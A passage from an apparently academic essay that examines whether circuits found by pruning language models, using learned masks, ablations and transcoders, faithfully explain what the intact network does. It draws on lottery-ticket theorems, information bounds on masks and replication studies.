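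Some researchers reply that they only need methods that work on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on it but fail at the real goal. This seems right, and it applies to pruning. The main route and the spare route both succeed on the test sentences, so a researcher cannot tell from those sentences which route will matter later.

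In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could read about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments. Their estimate depends heavily on how annotators read verbs such as "encodes", a word Craver also warns about.

They are more pessimistic about the top rung, where they think most claims can't be verified without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for claims about particular components, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only those components changed and see what the network does. Claims about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, are harder to verify because the researcher may not know which activations to change.

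### Every science starts with possible mechanisms

Defenders of circuits can reply that the skeptic is describing an early stage of ordinary science. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that scientists searching for a mechanism typically begin by carefully describing the phenomenon. Observations of behavior, including odd cases and breakdowns, then help them develop sketches and plausible models. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real mechanism, and the best level depends on the researcher's goal.

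This is a good defense of publishing possible mechanisms, but it doesn't supply the missing premise. Accepting several levels of description doesn't make a circuit that the intact network never uses a mechanistic explanation of that network, because a mechanistic account at any level has to describe causes that are actually operating.

The defenders' better point is that researchers have already tested some circuits in the intact network. For example, Wang and colleagues searched route by route, and Gao and colleagues deleted nodes and predicted errors on long lists. The skeptic's argument is strongest against a circuit produced by a learned mask and compared with the full network only by its outputs.

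### Evidence that would move a circuit up the scale

Hu and colleagues separate several steps that researchers tend to run together. Adapted to a circuit, they suggest the following evidence, in roughly increasing order of difficulty:

1. **Activity:** the kept parts respond to the task in the intact network, and not only after an ablation. This rules out a dormant spare route.
2. **Use:** when a researcher removes or changes the information a part carries, later parts and the output change as expected. Information can be present without affecting anything. In human vision, for example, researchers can read an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people will categorize it.
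3. **Role:** the researcher says what operation a part performs and predicts where an intervention will have effects, when, and what it will leave alone. A drop in performance fits many possible roles, whereas a specific pattern of effects fits few.
4. **Organization:** interventions on several parts, separately and together, show how their roles depend on one another.
5. **Stability:** the account survives reasonable changes in the ablation, the metric and the inputs. If it survives only at a more abstract level, the researcher should state it at that level.

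Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with mice that have to remember a planned movement through a short delay. Activity on both sides of one brain area predicts the movement. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but after they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown. The equivalent experiment in GPT-2 small is to knock out the name-movers and their backups separately and then together.

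The CodeLlama circuit's accuracy, taken alone, supports only a how-possibly explanation. The indirect-object circuit is a how-plausibly explanation. There is good evidence that the model uses many of the circuit's heads and that they play the roles assigned to them, but the worst completeness scores show that the account of how the circuit is organized is unfinished. Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit is close to a how-actually explanation. They could bring it closer by cutting its nine connections one at a time in the intact model, and by separately cutting the same nodes' 32 other connections to check that the model still closes strings without them.

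## What fixed weights guarantee and what a learned mask can still build

A successful pruning experiment shows at least that the network contains parts that can do the task under the chosen ablation. This conclusion is safe because the weights stay fixed. But the mask comes from a search, sometimes over millions of on/off choices, and a large enough search can assemble an ability that the network never had.

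### What the constraint secures

For zero ablation, we can write down exactly what a pruning experiment establishes. Let $w$ be the network's weights, $m$ a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and $f(x;\ w)$ the output on input $x$. The researcher has found an $m$ such that

$$B\big(f(x;\ m \odot w)\big) = B\big(f(x;\ w)\big)$$

for the tested inputs, where $B$ picks out the behavior of interest and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its zero or one.

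Every nonzero number in $m \odot w$ is a weight of the original network, in its original position. The researcher has learned no new weights, and such a subnetwork exists in this particular network. Anyone who has the weights and the mask can check this by running the subnetwork. An explanation built from separate parts, such as LIME's formula, does not guarantee that those parts exist in the network.

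The guarantee doesn't cover anything fitted in addition to the mask, such as the output layer that Cao and colleagues trained or the scale and shift that Gao and colleagues applied to their circuits' logits. It doesn't cover ablation values either. For example, freezing a head at its average output adds to the residual stream a constant that is not one of the network's weights.

The guarantee also covers only the weights, and not what they compute together. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons:

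$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we delete the second neuron, the network returns zero for every negative input. The remaining weights are all original, but together they compute a function that the full network does not. A search that rewarded this function would find the mask that produces it.

### Masks on networks that have learned nothing

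The clearest evidence that masks can create abilities comes from untrained networks, whose weights are random and whose answers are no better than guesses. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze the weights of such networks and used gradient descent to learn only a mask. The masked network reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which guessing gets 10% right. The best result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was 65.4%. Random masks left the MNIST network at chance.

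In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a network normally, noted which weights had ended up large without changing sign, and kept only those weights in the original, untrained network. This pruned network classified about 80% of the digits correctly, though the only information it received from the trained network was a list of zeros and ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is itself a form of training.

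Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives each weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. They tested it on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. The table compares masks on ordinary random weights, masks on weights with random signs but the same size within each layer, and networks with trained weights.

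| Network and task | Mask, random weights | Mask, random signs only | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.4% | 66.2% | 75.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The 73.3% figure matches that of a trained ResNet-34, a well-known image network. The masked network had slightly fewer weights, 20.6 million against 21.8 million.

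A network can learn by choosing among fixed weight values even when zero is not one of them. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that gives each connection several random values and learns which one to use. A network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST with two options per connection and 98.2% with eight.

The researchers measured these accuracies on images they had not used to choose the masks, so the masks had not simply memorized answers. Researchers often support a circuit similarly, by showing that it works on new examples of the same task. This test rules out memorization, but a mask that builds a general solution out of random weights will also pass it.

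### Why random numbers are enough

Suppose we need a connection of strength 0.5 and have five random weights: 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.15. We cannot change the weights, but we can choose which to keep, and the network adds up the ones we keep. Keeping 0.4 and 0.15 gives 0.55. Keeping 0.9, −0.7 and 0.15 gives 0.35, and −0.3 and 0.15 give −0.15.

We either keep or remove each weight, so five weights give $2^5 = 32$ choices. These produce 28 different totals, and every number from −0.5 to 0.5 is within 0.075 of one of them. If we could keep only one weight, the error could be as large as 0.225. Each extra weight doubles the number of choices, so 20 weights give more than a million.

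Choosing the values whose sum comes closest to a target is known as the subset-sum problem. George Lueker proved in 1998 that a number of random values proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is very likely enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of any target in a fixed range. For an error of 0.01, a researcher who may keep only one value needs on the order of 100 to choose from. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) allowed about 21 per weight when they rebuilt a trained MNIST network out of random numbers. The rebuilt network had the same accuracy as the original, 97.19%. Solving the subset-sum problems for all 397,000 weights took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

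### From one weight to a whole network

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy after training. In the strong version, the subnetwork needs no training.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof of the strong version. They consider any target network $F$ with bounded weights and a random network with twice as many layers. If the random network is wide enough, it very probably contains a subnetwork $\tilde{G}$ such that

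$$\sup_{\|x\| \le 1} \left|\tilde{G}(x) - F(x)\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that the two outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input of length up to 1. To imitate one weight of the target, the proof finds routes through two random layers along which the weights multiply to nearly the right number. A given route is suitable with a probability of roughly $\varepsilon/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so a layer with many more than $d/\varepsilon$ neurons will almost certainly contain one.

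Pensia and colleagues reduced the required width by adding up several routes, as in the subset-sum example. For a target of width $d$ with $l$ layers, a random network with $2l$ layers needs a width of only

$$O\!\left(d\,\log\frac{d\,l}{\min(\varepsilon, \delta)}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

Their result applies to every target of that size at once. The same random network contains one subnetwork that approximates a given classifier and another that approximates that classifier with all its labels swapped. Since such a network contains a subnetwork for every task that a network of the target's size could do, the existence of one is no evidence of what the full network normally does.

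The theorems have three limits. They guarantee that a good mask exists, but Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best one. They concern random weights, whereas interpretability researchers prune trained networks, whose weights are far from independent. They also require the random network to be larger than its target, but this gives researchers little reassurance, because the tasks they choose for circuits are tiny compared with the networks they prune.

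### Transformers and coarser masks

The early proofs do not cover attention, in which a head multiplies queries by keys to compute how much it attends to each position. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that only the product of the query and key matrices affects this computation. They therefore treat the target's two matrices as one merged matrix, and prune the two random matrices so that their product approximates it. The same method works for the matrices that determine what the head copies.

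Their theorem covers whole transformers, but only ones without the normalization layers that real transformers have. In a test with a single attention head, the error fell roughly as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, where $n$ is the head's internal width, so adding about 12 to the width halved it. They also used edge-popup on randomly weighted GPT-2 models with normalization and measured how well the masked models predicted Wikipedia text. When they scaled up the random query and key weights by a factor of about 2.8, as their theory suggested, the masked models predicted the text nearly as well as trained ones.

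Masks that remove whole neurons are much weaker than masks that remove single weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which a random network with one hidden layer has to approximate a single neuron with input dimension $d$ to within an error $\varepsilon$. If the mask can remove only whole neurons, and every neuron has the same output weight, the network needs a width of at least about $d/\varepsilon$ (unless it is exponentially wide in $d$). If the mask can remove individual weights, a width of about $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ is enough. Making the error ten times smaller therefore requires a network about ten times wider when the mask removes neurons, but only a fixed number of extra neurons when it removes weights.

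This result favors circuits made of whole components. Deleting a neuron or an attention head removes everything it does, so the researcher cannot turn it into a different component by cutting some of its inputs. But the lower bound applies to a mask that must match the target on every input in a region, while a circuit usually has to distinguish between two answers on similar sentences, which is much easier. None of these theorems directly covers the masks in Bhaskar and colleagues' work, where cutting one edge removes an entire signal between two components.

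### How much a mask can carry

Since these theorems don't cover most circuits, it helps to have a limit that applies to any mask. Suppose a mask keeps 1,158 of the roughly 32,500 edges in GPT-2 small, which is close to the share that Bhaskar and colleagues kept for the indirect-object task. The number of ways to choose $k$ edges from $n$ is $\binom{n}{k}$, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to record one choice:

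$$\log_2 \binom{32{,}500}{1{,}158} \approx 7{,}200 \text{ bits}.$$

That is about 900 bytes, or a short paragraph of plain text. The search can have added at most this much information to the subnetwork by choosing edges.

The limit varies enormously with the kind of mask:

| What the mask selects | Choice | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 26 of 144 | About 95 bits |
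| Edges in GPT-2 small | 1,158 of 32,500 | About 7,200 bits |
| Weights in Wide ResNet-50 | 30% of 69 million | About 60 million bits |

What a learned mask can build also depends on the share of weights it keeps. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and they point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest near 50%. Circuits usually keep only a few percent, which leaves fewer possible subnetworks.

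The 7,200 bits are an upper limit on how much information the search could have added, and the actual amount may be lower. A mask that isolates a genuine mechanism takes just as many bits to write down, because it still has to record which edges belong to the mechanism. In that case the bits describe the network. They are a problem only to the extent that they supply a solution the network did not have.

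Many masks may also work equally well. If a share $q$ of all masks of a given size would pass the test, finding one that passes takes only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Recording which of the five weights above to keep takes 5 bits, but 5 of the 32 possible choices give a total within 0.1 of the target of 0.5, so finding one of those takes fewer than 3 bits. If one edge mask in a million could do the indirect-object task, the search would have needed to contribute only about 20 bits. Researchers rarely know $q$, so they usually cannot calculate how many bits the search contributed.

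In the worst case, the ceiling of 7,200 bits would be enough to specify roughly 1,100 weights of a newly designed network, because it takes about 6.6 bits to specify a number between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. That would be more than enough for a simple task, since Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit has only nine edges. By contrast, the 95 bits for a circuit selected by whole heads could specify about 14 weights, so such a circuit is much harder to dismiss as a product of the search. However, the 95 bits don't include Wang and colleagues' choice of the positions in the sentence at which each head matters.

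### Controls for what the search can build

The most direct way to test how much a mask search can build is to run it on a copy of the network with random weights, where there is no learned mechanism to find. On word dependencies, Cao and colleagues' mask did far worse with a random copy of BERT than with the trained one, so most of its success depended on what BERT had learned.

This control has a weakness, because a trained network contains more useful features for a mask to combine than random weights do. BERT might contain many useful features of language without ever combining them to do the task in question. Training a mask could combine them for the first time in BERT and still fail on the random copy.

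A nonsense task addresses that weakness. The researcher invents an arbitrary rule, such as answering "Mary" whenever the sentence has an even number of words, and searches for a mask that makes the same trained network follow it. The intact network was not trained to follow the rule, so a mask that succeeds must have built the ability. A replication of Gao and colleagues' work found that masks can succeed on such a task. Comparing the nonsense task with the real one is fair only if the two are about equally hard and both searches have the same budget.

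Researchers more often compare a circuit with a random subnetwork of the same size. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that removes edges from GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven behaviors not used in training. Random subnetworks of equal size reproduced none of the behaviors. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but not that the intact network uses those edges. Zhou and colleagues' learned masks would pass the same test, since they scored 95.3% where random masks scored about 10%, even though the underlying network had no mechanism.

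Khadka also checked whether the circuits contained the heads that other researchers had identified. The circuits included, for example, 11 of 12 known components for subject–verb agreement and all 7 for choosing a pronoun of the right gender. This overlap is better evidence, because a search that was free to build its own solution would have no particular reason to choose the same parts. But the check relies on the earlier studies being right about the components, and it can't be used for a behavior nobody has studied.

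A subnetwork that does better than the full network is a warning sign. If GPT-2 small gets some sentences wrong and its circuit gets them right, the circuit does not explain those errors, and the search may have improved the network instead of describing it. A higher score does not prove that the search changed how the remaining heads work, though, because removing the negative name-mover heads raises the score even if the others work exactly as before.

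One precaution is to reward the mask for reproducing the full network's probabilities instead of the right answers. Khadka's faithfulness score does this:

$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{D_{\mathrm{KL,\,cut}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the full network and the circuit, and $D_{\mathrm{KL,\,cut}}$ is the divergence when every edge is cut. The score reaches 1 only if the circuit matches the full network, errors included, so outperforming it counts against the circuit. This makes it harder to build a substitute, but not impossible, because a wide enough random network also contains subnetworks that copy a target's mistakes.

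### What researchers gain by changing the weights

Since fixed weights don't guarantee the right mechanism, a researcher might give them up for a network that is easier to interpret. The simplest way is to retrain the weights that remain after pruning. Zhou and colleagues report that Frankle and Carbin could remove 95% to 99.5% of a network's weights without hurting performance if they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained them. The resulting network is much smaller, but its individual weights are no easier to interpret. The retrained weights also belong to a new network, and they may have learned the task during retraining, as largely happened with Cao and colleagues' fully reset BERT.

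Replacement models make a larger change. A transcoder is a separately trained substitute for an MLP. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The features connect to one another simply enough that a researcher can separate the part of a connection that depends on the current text from the part that doesn't. This is very difficult in an ordinary MLP.

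In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of their own layer and several later ones. They then traced how the features influence one another on a particular prompt. The resulting graphs are easier to read than a pruned network, but strictly they describe the replacement model rather than the original.

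In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic shows how the two can differ. The target is the absolute-value network from earlier in this section, applied separately to each number in a list. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the correct two features for each position. When 5% of the training examples are the same list, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder develops an extra feature that recognizes this list and produces the whole answer at once.

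The transcoder's outputs are still right, but it has memorized a list that the target never memorized. Training encourages this because it penalizes the transcoder for having many active features, and the memorized list needs only one instead of the three that the correct method needs. If the first number in the list increases slightly, only the first output changes in the target, but the extra feature in the transcoder raises all three.

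Olah's partial remedy is to compare the two networks' Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes. Adding a penalty for the difference,

$$\left\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\rVert_F^2,$$

removed the memorized feature, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work preliminary, and a transcoder could satisfy the penalty in unintended ways.

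Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a network with hand-set weights that takes four true-or-false inputs. Its first layer checks whether exactly one of the first two inputs is true, and does the same for the last two. Its second layer checks whether both conditions hold. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output exactly, using only first-layer features that worked as a lookup table. A feature that is already active can contribute to later layers while adding almost nothing to the training penalty, so training favors this shortcut. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer did not show this imbalance. The difference is consistent with the same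 problem, but nobody knows the true circuits well enough to confirm it.

A mask can't add a memorized feature of this kind as new weights, and it has far less freedom than a transcoder. With 10,000 features per layer, the cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small has almost 700 million trained weights, about six times as many as the model itself. But researchers train transcoders on general text rather than one task, and require them to match the original network's signals at every layer. As Olah notes, this greatly limits how far the transcoder's steps can diverge from the network's. Researchers usually judge a mask only by the final output, which is a weaker standard.

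Gao and colleagues go further with their bridges, replacing the entire network. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with an encoder and a decoder at each step that translate between the two models' activations. During training they also run hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and they penalize any departure from the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then look for a small circuit in the sparse model and test it on the dense one.

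In one test, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of Python should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

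| Approach | Gain in readability | Loss of identity with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with fixed weights | Fewer parts to examine | The weights are the same, but the signals may differ |
| Retrained remainder | Even fewer parts | The kept weights have changed |
| Transcoder replacement model | Features with simple connections | New weights replace the MLPs |
| Bridged sparse model | Very small circuits of simple parts | No weights in common |

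The bridge experiments show that the dense model uses information about the type of quotation mark, and that the researchers located this information. They are weaker evidence that the dense model closes strings by the same steps as the sparse one, because a model that used the information differently might respond to the change in the same way. Pruning the dense model itself avoids translating between the two models, but yields much larger circuits.

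## Whether the kept parts do the same job once the rest is removed

A mask does not change the kept weights, but deleting components changes the sum that the remaining components receive as input. A kept component then applies the same function to different inputs, so it may do a different job.

Suppose a node adds two signals. One is −1 on female names and 0 on male names, and the other is +1 on every name. The node is then 0 on female names and +1 on male names, so it looks like a detector of male names. If a researcher sets the second signal to zero without changing any weights, the node becomes −1 on female names and 0 on male names. Its values on male and female names still differ by 1, but a later neuron that responds only when the node is positive can no longer detect male names. Another neuron, which receives the node's output through a negative weight and was inactive on all names,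 now responds to female ones.

### A weak signal scaled up

Normalization can change the inputs of many kept components at once. A transformer repeatedly divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. For simplicity, assume the number equals that size. In a full network, 20 components might each push the stream by 0.25 toward the right answer, for a total of 5, while the stream has size 10. After the division, the signal is 0.5. Suppose a circuit keeps two of the 20 components, which together supply only 0.5. If deleting everything else shrinks the stream to size 1, the signal after the division is again 0.5, so the circuit matches the full network even though its signal before the division was a tenth as large.

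Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive this effect for a single attention head with no later components to react to its removal. If $\ell$ is the logit of the correct token and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

where $S'$ is the divisor after the ablation. For example, let the logit be 10, let the head supply 2 of it, and let the ablation shrink the divisor from 10 to 9. The first term adds 1.1 and the second subtracts 2.2, so the logit falls by only 1.1 and the head seems about half as important as it was. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one such head in the small model Pythia-160M had its largest effect. Zero ablation shrank the divisor every time, and replacing the head's output with its average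 did so 98.75% of the time.

When researchers remove part of a network, later parts tend to make up for it, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that one attention layer compensated for the ablation of another. By one estimate, normalization may account for 30% of self-repair. It can't be the whole cause. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 small in which researchers held the normalization divisors at their original values during the ablation. They could still identify the backup heads, which are the attention heads that compensate, slightly better than before, so the heads themselves respond to the removal.

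### A replication of the sparse-model circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program posted on the forum LessWrong, tests whether the kept parts of circuits like those of Gao and colleagues do the same job once the rest of the model is removed. The author trained four two-layer models on simple stories, one dense and three sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero in the sparse models. Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

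The first task was to choose a pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". The second was a simplified indirect-object task, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The third was to end a sentence with a period or a question mark.

In the nonsense-task control, the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. It is mildly reassuring that the real pronoun task, which the model had learned, took only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. But a researcher would probably be pleased to find a 30-node circuit for a real behavior. The model already tells male names from female ones, so the mask may only have had to connect that information to new words. Even so, the model did not ordinarily follow the resulting rule.

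In the circuit for the real pronoun task, all the attention nodes belonged to one head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned model, it attends equally to every word because the mask deleted all the nodes that compute where to attend. The circuit still works because the nodes it kept for the copied value respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the sentence gives it the same information that the full model gets by attending to the name.

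The author also compared individual nodes in the two models:

| Circuit and layer | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Indirect object, second layer | At the last word, its sign gives the first person's gender | At the last word, it doesn't depend on the first name |
| Question marks, second layer | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the end of a sentence, it doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question |

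A shift in the baseline, as in the example at the start of this section, could explain the first row but not the other two, where the pruned node carries information that the same node lacks in the full model. This could happen if two inputs cancel in the full model and the mask deleted one of them.

The last test concerned which rule the circuits follow. Pruning for the indirect-object task used only sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning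 runs with different random starting points, 77 met the loss threshold. Many of the resulting 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. These circuits kept the full model's weights but followed the second rule, which the full model mostly doesn't use.

Normalization was part of the problem. The residual stream was smaller in the pruned models, and when the author froze the normalization divisors at their values in the full model, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. Freezing made the circuits handle same-gender sentences better in one model and worse in a smaller one. The author thinks freezing is right in principle but doesn't fully solve the problem. Every run on a given model and task used the same pruning settings, which may also have suited one model better than the other.

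Another check was ambiguous. The author ranked the full model's nodes by how much ablating each one hurt performance on the task, and all the circuits examined were missing many of the top nodes. But many of the missing nodes had dense activations with no obvious meaning. The author suspects that these nodes only keep other activations in their usual range, and so doesn't treat their absence as proof that the circuits are wrong.

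### How far the replication reaches

The author concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed but says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, because researchers can study sparse models without isolating one task at a time. For example, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an attempt to understand individual weights over the whole training distribution.

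The replication also differed from Gao and colleagues' method by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite, that averages give smaller circuits. In hindsight, the replication's author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. The failures therefore show how this kind of pruning can go wrong, but Gao and colleagues' own circuits may suffer less from them.

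Their best evidence, the predicted errors on long lists and the failures after they deleted the circuits' nodes, also came from the intact model. A circuit that followed the wrong rule would probably not have predicted those errors.

### The ablation helps to define the circuit

Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that a circuit's score depends on how researchers run the test. They list six choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute, and whether to treat each position in the text separately. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made a different combination of choices. The order of the arithmetic also matters. On the indirect-object circuit, computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher score than averaging first and then computing the percentage.

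Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so the correct algorithm is known. It reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The model uses one of its edges only to get each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the signal on that edge with its value on another input doesn't change the output, so by this test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. But replacing the signal with zero removes the positions, so by this test the edge does belong. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of inputs is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation.

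The same sensitivity appears in larger models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how a model with 4 billion parameters learns made-up labels from examples in its prompt. They kept 67 attention heads at the final position and replaced the others there with averages over ordinary text. The model's preference for the right label disappeared, but keeping a random set of heads, or none, did no worse. The substitute values had pushed the residual stream so far from its usual state that the test could not separate good circuits from bad ones. When the substitute values came from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the preference, and random sets did much worse. The match had to be very close. Gao and Gao's first attempt mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which shifted the results by up to about the size of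 the whole effect.

Researchers can also optimize the constant that replaces each removed part. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does this and finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablations did. Optimizing the constants avoids blaming a circuit for damage caused by a badly chosen one. But the constants, like the mask, are then chosen for good performance, so the score is weaker evidence that the kept parts are doing their usual jobs.

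### When a worse circuit scores higher

Removing the rest of a network changes the inputs to the components that are kept. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this change "context distortion" in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, and ask whether it can lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit even when a better one of the same size is available.

They give each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score $F$ is the negative of the KL divergence from the full model, so higher is better. The behavioral score $Q$ is usually the share of answers on separate test prompts that match the full model's answers, mistakes included. If $B$ is the circuit with better behavior and $W$ the one with worse behavior, faithfulness misranks the pair when

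$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues first generated pairs of circuits without a discovery algorithm, by swapping parts of a published circuit for an equal number from outside it. One task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. When they computed $F$ with signals from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% of the pairs. When they used zeros instead, it misranked 53.4%, and in those misranked pairs the circuit that $F$ ranked higher had a $Q$ that was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

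They then compared circuits that four automated methods had found on four language-model tasks. With signals from other prompts, the misranking rate was between 13.2% and 24.4%, depending on the method. These mistakes were mostly small, with an average loss in $Q$ of between about 1 and 2 percentage points. Some of the reversals are probably noise, since each task had only 100 test prompts.

To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts. They kept both circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on the separate test prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, and for 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups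 of connections was enough. Kept parts can evidently depend heavily on a few outside signals, though Geng and colleagues point out that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself.

The weak point is $Q$, which itself measures behavior under ablation. Geng and colleagues always measure it with signals from other prompts, so a "better" circuit is one that works better in that artificial setting. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that the choice between the two ablations strongly affects which circuit is preferred, but it doesn't establish which ablation is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the full model's answers without containing its mechanism.

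Their tests on small models with known mechanisms are more convincing on this point. In one of these models, they compared the known circuit with edited versions of it. Under zero ablation, the circuit with worse behavior ranked higher on $F$ in 71.7% of the comparisons, with an average loss of 61 percentage points. Zero ablation can therefore do badly even when the correct circuit is known.

GPT-2 small's errors show how much the heads in a circuit depend on signals from outside it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several indirect-object circuits by replacing those outside signals with averages. The circuits agreed with the model on at least 97.3% of the sentences it got right, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. For the 26-head circuit, they searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors when restored. Restoring 63 combinations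 of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. In one sentence, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition and name-mover heads, and the circuit then picked "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the full model does. The name-mover heads were already in the circuit, but they retrieved a different name without those inputs.

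### What the mechanism and idealization views can still claim

The mechanism view requires the kept parts to do the same job in the full network as in the circuit. Two nodes in the replication clearly do not meet this requirement, and neither does the attention head that no longer selects a word. A researcher who labels parts by watching the pruned network may therefore give them labels that are false of the original. This is most worrying when the circuit comes from a learned mask and nobody has examined its parts in the intact model. It is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, because they traced routes and tested heads with most of the model running. Even there, Zhang and colleagues' results limit the claim to sentences the model gets right.

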